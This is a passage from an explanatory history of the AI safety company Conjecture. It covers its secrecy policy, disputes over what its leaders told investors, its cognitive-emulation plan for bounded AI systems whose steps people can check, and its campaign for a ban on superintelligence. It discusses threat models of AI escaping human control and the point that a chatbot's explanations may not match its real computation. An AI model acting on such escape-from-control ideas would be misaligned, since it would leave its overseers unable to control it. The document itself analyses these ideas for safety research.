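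Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project. Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line for the role. To add someone to a secret project, a member had to consult the project leader and give the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any dispute and could veto even a unanimous choice. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The company was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, as trusted outsiders.

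Anyone who deliberately leaked information, including senior leaders, would be fired. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, kept Leahy as coordinator but defined the line of succession by job title.

Omega objected that this arrangement gave the chief executive even more power than usual. Employees hold technology companies to account partly by protesting or leaving. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after its staff protested. Conjecture's employees could not protest against projects they did not know about. Omega also noted that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the policy, and doubted that it would last because Leahy had changed his mind before. In 2019 he planned to release a large model, but others persuaded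 him to hold it back. In 2021 he argued for releasing models, and he later adopted one of the strictest policies in the field.

Some readers saw the policy as a strength. One thought that having such a document put Conjecture far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another trusted Leahy with the secrets because he, like everyone else, didn't want to die in an AI catastrophe. That is a reason to expect good intentions, but it doesn't protect against bad judgement. The policy had real safeguards, including outside reviewers and rules for senior leaders, but almost all of them limited who could learn a secret. They did little to restrict what the company could do with one, which was Omega's main concern.

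The policy also had practical drawbacks. One reader warned that a coordinator busy with other projects would hold up research. Another pointed out that the unanimity rule made a secret harder to release as more people learned it. In adamShimi's session, Daniel Paleka noted that secrecy would deter academic partners who needed publications. Conjecture had hoped that shared rules would help organisations exchange sensitive ideas. By mid-2023 it reported that many had expressed support, but none had publicly committed to a similar policy.

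### What investors and officials heard

Omega's most serious charge was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most persuasive. A safety researcher recalled him saying he would tell investors that the company was very interested in products, though its main focus was safety. Omega also heard that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing in the AI safety field to government officials, and that its policy work was losing goodwill. Omega gave no details because their sources wanted confidentiality, and acknowledged that this would make it hard for the company to respond.

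Marius Hobbhahn, who had asked current and former staff, disputed the claim about investors. He understood that Leahy had been very direct about wanting to reduce existential risk and that every investor knew what they were paying for. He added that individuals investing their own money often care about more than profit. Rohin Shah was unconvinced. He argued that venture capitalists normally want a return, and he saw no strong reason to believe Hobbhahn's sources over Omega's.

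Omega then accepted that Leahy had mentioned alignment to investors, and said only that his pitch had made products sound like the main purpose. Their sources had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. Hobbhahn said he could not tell who was right.

Outright deception about the mission is unlikely, because the founders had announced the mission openly and Plural publicly described the company as a start-up "dedicated to applied and scalable AI Alignment research". It is quite possible that the founders emphasised different things in different private meetings, but outsiders cannot check this.

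The charge about officials relied partly on Omega's low opinion of Conjecture's research. When a reader asked what Omega meant by expertise, Omega cited research quality. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic safety group, replied that an expert advising a government mainly needs to understand the problem and the range of opinion about it. Judging by Leahy's talks, he thought Leahy understood both fairly well, and said the number of people he would call more expert was closer to ten than to a hundred.

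Omega had better evidence for an older example. In 2019 Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2, but his model had a perplexity of 43.79 on a standard test, compared with 29.41 for OpenAI's smallest GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Leahy publicly admitted that his evaluation was flawed and that he had tested a half-trained model. The episode shows that Leahy, then a student, was careless but corrected himself, and it is weak evidence of what he told investors three years later.

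### Stability AI and the race

Omega also held Leahy partly responsible for the rise of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there. Stability AI credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion and later raised $100 million. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities staff at Stability AI and the alignment staff at Conjecture. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, and others had privately warned Leahy that an open collective would be hard to control.

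Conjecture's leaders replied that Omega was blaming the wrong company. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it, and that anyone who cared about the race should therefore oppose those companies and push for a ban. Omega agreed that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic, but said this did not excuse Conjecture's part in it.

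The link between EleutherAI and Stability AI is well supported, though nobody can say how far Mostaque would have got without it. In their reply, the leaders discuss the size of the harm but do not dispute the link. The reply also fits their reliance on founder control, because if a laboratory's conduct depends mainly on what its leaders want, it matters most who those leaders are. But EleutherAI's leaders had not wanted to start another AGI company, and their open project still helped one to form.

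## From cognitive emulation to campaigning and closure

By February 2023 Conjecture had replaced its original research programme with cognitive emulation (CoEm), a plan to build AI out of small, human-like reasoning steps that people could check. In the same period its leaders began campaigning for governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and the campaign continued after the research ended.

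### Why the first agenda ended

By November 2022, Conjecture was dissatisfied with its research. It held several written discussions with people from other organisations, and in one with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, on 11 December, Alfour gave broader reasons for pessimism. Alfour thought that AI developers were in a race to the bottom, that alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and that little time remained to get better at it. Christiano thought developers would invest more in alignment than Alfour expected. Alfour also doubted that money and time would lead to progress.

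If Alfour was right, more research of the same kind would probably not finish in time. A safety company could then aim for something easier than alignment or try to slow the race, and Conjecture did both.

Leahy also turned against mechanistic interpretability, the field that had produced the company's best result. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that there were serious barriers to using it to make AGI safer, and that such research would by default probably do more harm than good. He gave the talk after the change of agenda, so it may reflect conclusions he reached later.

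The interpretability team did not stay to work on the new plan. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of the sparse-autoencoder report's three authors, moved to Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Marius Hobbhahn launched in 2023. Hobbhahn was therefore their colleague when he defended Conjecture's research against Omega that June. Black left the board in December. In *2 Years*, a review of the company's history, Leahy (2024) put the staff at 20, up from seven at the start.

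### What Conjecture proposed

Leahy and Alfour published the new plan, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), on 25 February. Its goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A system is bounded if its developers know in advance what it cannot do and can ensure it does not gain dangerous abilities unnoticed. An aligned AGI would have to pursue good ends even when nobody could supervise it, whereas a bounded system would not need good values, because a careful user could see what it was doing and its limits would keep it from doing great harm.

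Conjecture chose roughly human ability as the limit because laws and workplaces are designed for people, and people have long experience of how other people fail. The company did not claim that humans are inherently safe. As a test, it proposed that replacing the people in any organisation with CoEm systems should not much change how the organisation behaves.

Conjecture used "emulation" to mean emulating human reasoning rather than human brains. The economist Robin Hanson had written about "ems", computer copies of particular human brains. People might trust such a copy because they trust the copying process, but its workings would remain obscure. Conjecture wanted systems whose workings people could understand, and which would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what the corresponding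 human step would do and nothing else happened in the background.

Leahy and Alfour used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most modern machine learning and much human intuition. They accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep a record of where it was. They compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to label any section of code where that protection is off.

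Leahy and Alfour also wanted to keep a useful human trait, the ability to work hard at almost any goal. Employees do this for pay, and video game speedrunners do it to take seconds off a record. They expected that developers could reproduce this flexibility while mostly leaving out emotions, desires and values, but they gave no evidence that it can be separated from them so easily.

Cognitive emulation was meant as a stage on the way to alignment. Once bounded systems were capable enough, researchers would use them to speed up work on aligning superintelligence. Conjecture said on its website that it would build these systems by training language models for specific, predictable tasks, combining them with other components, automating real workflows, and working up to harder ones. It contrasted this with the "default" path of training one very general model as a core "brain" and then making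 it more powerful by turning it into an agent.

The plan resembles process-based supervision, in which developers judge an AI system on its reasoning steps and not just its final answer. In cognitive emulation, the developers would also decide what the steps are.

### An illustration: one insurance claim

An insurance claim illustrates the idea, though the example is not Conjecture's. Suppose a householder writes to claim £3,200 for water damage. On the default path, an insurer would give one general model the letter, the policy and access to the payment system, and tell it to settle the claim.

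A CoEm system would follow the steps of a human claims handler. A small language model would read the letter, record the date, cause and cost of the damage, and copy out the sentence that supports each entry. Ordinary code would confirm that those sentences appear in the letter and that the policy was in force on that date. Another small model would match the cause to a category in the policy, such as a burst pipe or a flood, or output "unclear". If the output was "unclear", a person would take over. Code would subtract the £250 that the householder must pay, leaving £2,950, and check this against the policy's limit. A human handler would then approve or refuse the payment.

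The only Magic is in the two language models, and neither can do much. The model that picks a category may pick the wrong one, but it cannot send an email or make a payment, because it can only output the labels on its list. If the final sum is wrong, the handler can trace the steps back to where the mistake began. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a collection of short summaries of his interviews and essays, attributes to him the similar aim of a system that would give its user a causal record of how it reached a result, which the user could compare with what the system had actually done. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is less reliable, because the explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

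Insurance claims are an easy case because insurers have already written down the rules. Conjecture needed systems that could also help with scientific research, and nobody has written down the steps by which a scientist thinks of a good hypothesis. Developers could leave the hypothesis to a large language model, but then the most important thinking would be Magic. Mistakes also accumulate over long chains of steps. If each of 50 independent steps is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only about 60% of the time, so the system would need checks that catch most errors.

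### The objections

Leahy and Alfour withheld nearly all technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful AI. As a result, readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong kept asking what the research would involve. One wrote that the text sounded like a wish, because anyone who knew how to build human-like systems without Magic would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Another guessed that Conjecture would use interpretability to explain a language model part by part. That reader knew only one relevant result in depth, a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt. The match that study found was clear only for a single-layer linear model.

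Secrecy may have been sensible if Conjecture had a method that would also speed up rivals. But outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping a method secret or had none, and its public research so far gave them little reason to assume it had one.

Readers also doubted that the approach could compete. One thought a small laboratory was most useful when it built things others could add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with interpretability. The reader argued that cognitive emulation would matter only if the company succeeded on an extraordinary scale, and that it was starting about seven years too late. Someone replied that a rival project to sequence the human genome had also started about seven years late and finished at about the same time as the original. The comparison does not help Conjecture's case much, because the rival caught up by using a different technology,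 whereas Leahy and Alfour admitted that theirs was the slower route to AGI.

They made the admission with an awkward analogy, in which cognitive emulation corresponds to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. DeepMind's later AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, was in some ways simpler and also far stronger, even though Deep Blue had required much more specialised human work. A sceptical reader made the same point about AI in general, saying that earlier researchers had tried to build intelligence from understandable parts and had poor results until they switched to deep learning.

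This reader also thought that an AGI capable enough to help substantially with alignment is probably not far from one capable enough to be dangerous. If an ordinary model reaches the helpful level first, its developers may reach the dangerous one before a CoEm system is ready to help.

Other objections concerned the human limit. Nobody knows how high human ability can go. People became surprisingly good at arithmetic, for example, once they had a good way of writing numbers. Developers could also run many CoEm systems at high speed, which might give the group the equivalent of thousands of years to think, even if no single system was cleverer than a person. One defender answered that developers could inspect and edit such a system, restore it to an earlier state and test it thousands of times, none of which is possible with a person. These powers would make each system easier to control,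 but they do not limit what a large, fast group could achieve. Conjecture's replacement test would have to cover the speed and number of systems as well as their intelligence.

A reader also questioned the company's confidence in human institutions, since the firms racing to build AGI are human institutions too. Another reader replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. They are, but regulators had decades to learn from failures.

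The proposal had already conceded some of this, including that malicious or careless users could still cause disaster. Leahy also discussed the limits in a June interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he acknowledged that a bounded system would carry out harmful instructions, and that it could become dangerous if people removed its limits or ran it inside an open-ended agent. Elsewhere he said that the safety case would rest on explicit assumptions and specifications, but not necessarily on formal proofs. The company also accepted that a CoEm system might be worse than a leading chatbot at some creative tasks, but hoped it would follow a fixed sequence of steps more reliably.

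These replies make the proposal more credible as a way to build dependable business software. They give less support to its larger purpose, because alignment research is creative work and the harmful users Leahy had in mind would not voluntarily choose the slower, more limited system. One reader had asked whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning the alternatives, and in practice it probably did.

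### The roadmap for 2025

In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, published on 2 December 2024, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. They predicted that AI on its current path would flood the world with worthless content, weaken cybersecurity, and eventually automate and replace all of humanity. They thought people were unlikely to survive being replaced.

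Leahy and Alfour compared training a neural network to growing a program from data instead of writing it line by line, as in traditional programming. They used "algorithmic cancer" for AI-generated content and recommendation systems that multiply and crowd out useful human work. Their remedy, as *Lessons from Connor Leahy* summarises it, was to apply good software engineering practices to AI. Developers would specify what each part should do, build the parts separately and test them. Leahy and Alfour mentioned formal guarantees only as a speculative possibility for the distant future.

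Conjecture also had a project in Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. The programme aims for AI whose safety can be checked mathematically. Researchers describe the relevant part of the world and the outcomes they want to rule out, and a separate checker must verify that the AI's proposed actions will avoid those outcomes. This is a stricter standard than a human-readable record of reasoning, because someone can follow every step of such a record and still overlook a mistake.

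A fair test of cognitive emulation would compare a CoEm system with an ordinary model on the same tasks, measuring how often each succeeded and how often each did something its developers had tried to rule out. The 2023 proposal contains no such measurements, and *Lessons from Connor Leahy* classes CoEm as a research programme rather than a validated safe architecture.

### The campaign against superintelligence

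Leahy's political work grew alongside the new research. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May he and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

He made more specific proposals in remarks at the House of Lords that year. He proposed liability for both developers and users when AI causes damage, a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and a tested procedure for shutting down powerful systems. The cap followed from his view that nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will have. If developers cannot tell how much computing power is dangerous, they can avoid reaching that amount only by staying well below it.

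In November Leahy attended the British government's AI Safety Summit, which he feared would achieve little. By then he was working with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for governments to pause AGI development. He and Alfour also criticised people who wanted AGI progress to stop but publicly asked for something milder because they thought a halt was unrealistic. Omega had accused Leahy of something similar, fitting his message to his audience.

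In 2024 Leahy and Alfour published The Compendium, a long argument about the AGI race and how to avoid a catastrophe. Their co-authors, Adam Shimi, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti, had all worked at Conjecture, and Miotti had gone on to found the campaign group ControlAI.

By 2026 Leahy was calling for an international ban on superintelligence, with monitoring to enforce it. He argued that human organisations could not reliably control AI far more capable than themselves, and that governments had to act before such AI existed because they would be unable to regain control afterwards. He considered voluntary promises too weak because each company fears that its rivals will continue. He thought governments could detect violations because training advanced AI requires large data centres and chips from a small number of suppliers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents the same policy to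 the public as a way to prevent human extinction.

Alfour's pessimism in December 2022 is the reason not to rely on research instead. If alignment is very hard and the race leaves only a few years, a small laboratory, as Conjecture had been, can't expect to solve it in time. A ban would also give slower methods such as cognitive emulation a chance to catch up.

Critics can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still doubt that a ban is feasible. One otherwise sympathetic reader of the CoEm proposal thought regulation could slow the race somewhat but not stop it, and probably wouldn't slow it enough for the safest methods to be ready. Limits on computing power also become less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits. Leahy argued against fatalism, saying that builders can always choose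 to stop and that public institutions exist partly to help competitors stop together. In 2025 he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should prevent superintelligence at home and abroad, then regulate related technologies that have both civilian and dangerous uses.

### The end of the project

Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close, in "Conjecture: A Retrospective", an essay in his newsletter *Expedition to the Far Lands*. According to the summary *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, the end came after a change of product strategy in 2025, which it presents as an example of how lack of funding and commercial competition can redirect safety research. Leahy may have weighed the causes differently.

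Leahy still saw advantages in having been based in London, away from San Francisco's enthusiasm for faster AI development. He wrote that he still wanted technology to improve people's lives, but that society had developed powerful technologies faster than the institutions to govern them. He chose policy work next and joined ControlAI, which he had advised, as its US Director.

Alfour had continued to write with Leahy at least until the roadmap of December 2024.

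In September 2026, six months after Leahy's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, was the first in the United States to propose banning the development of superintelligent AI.
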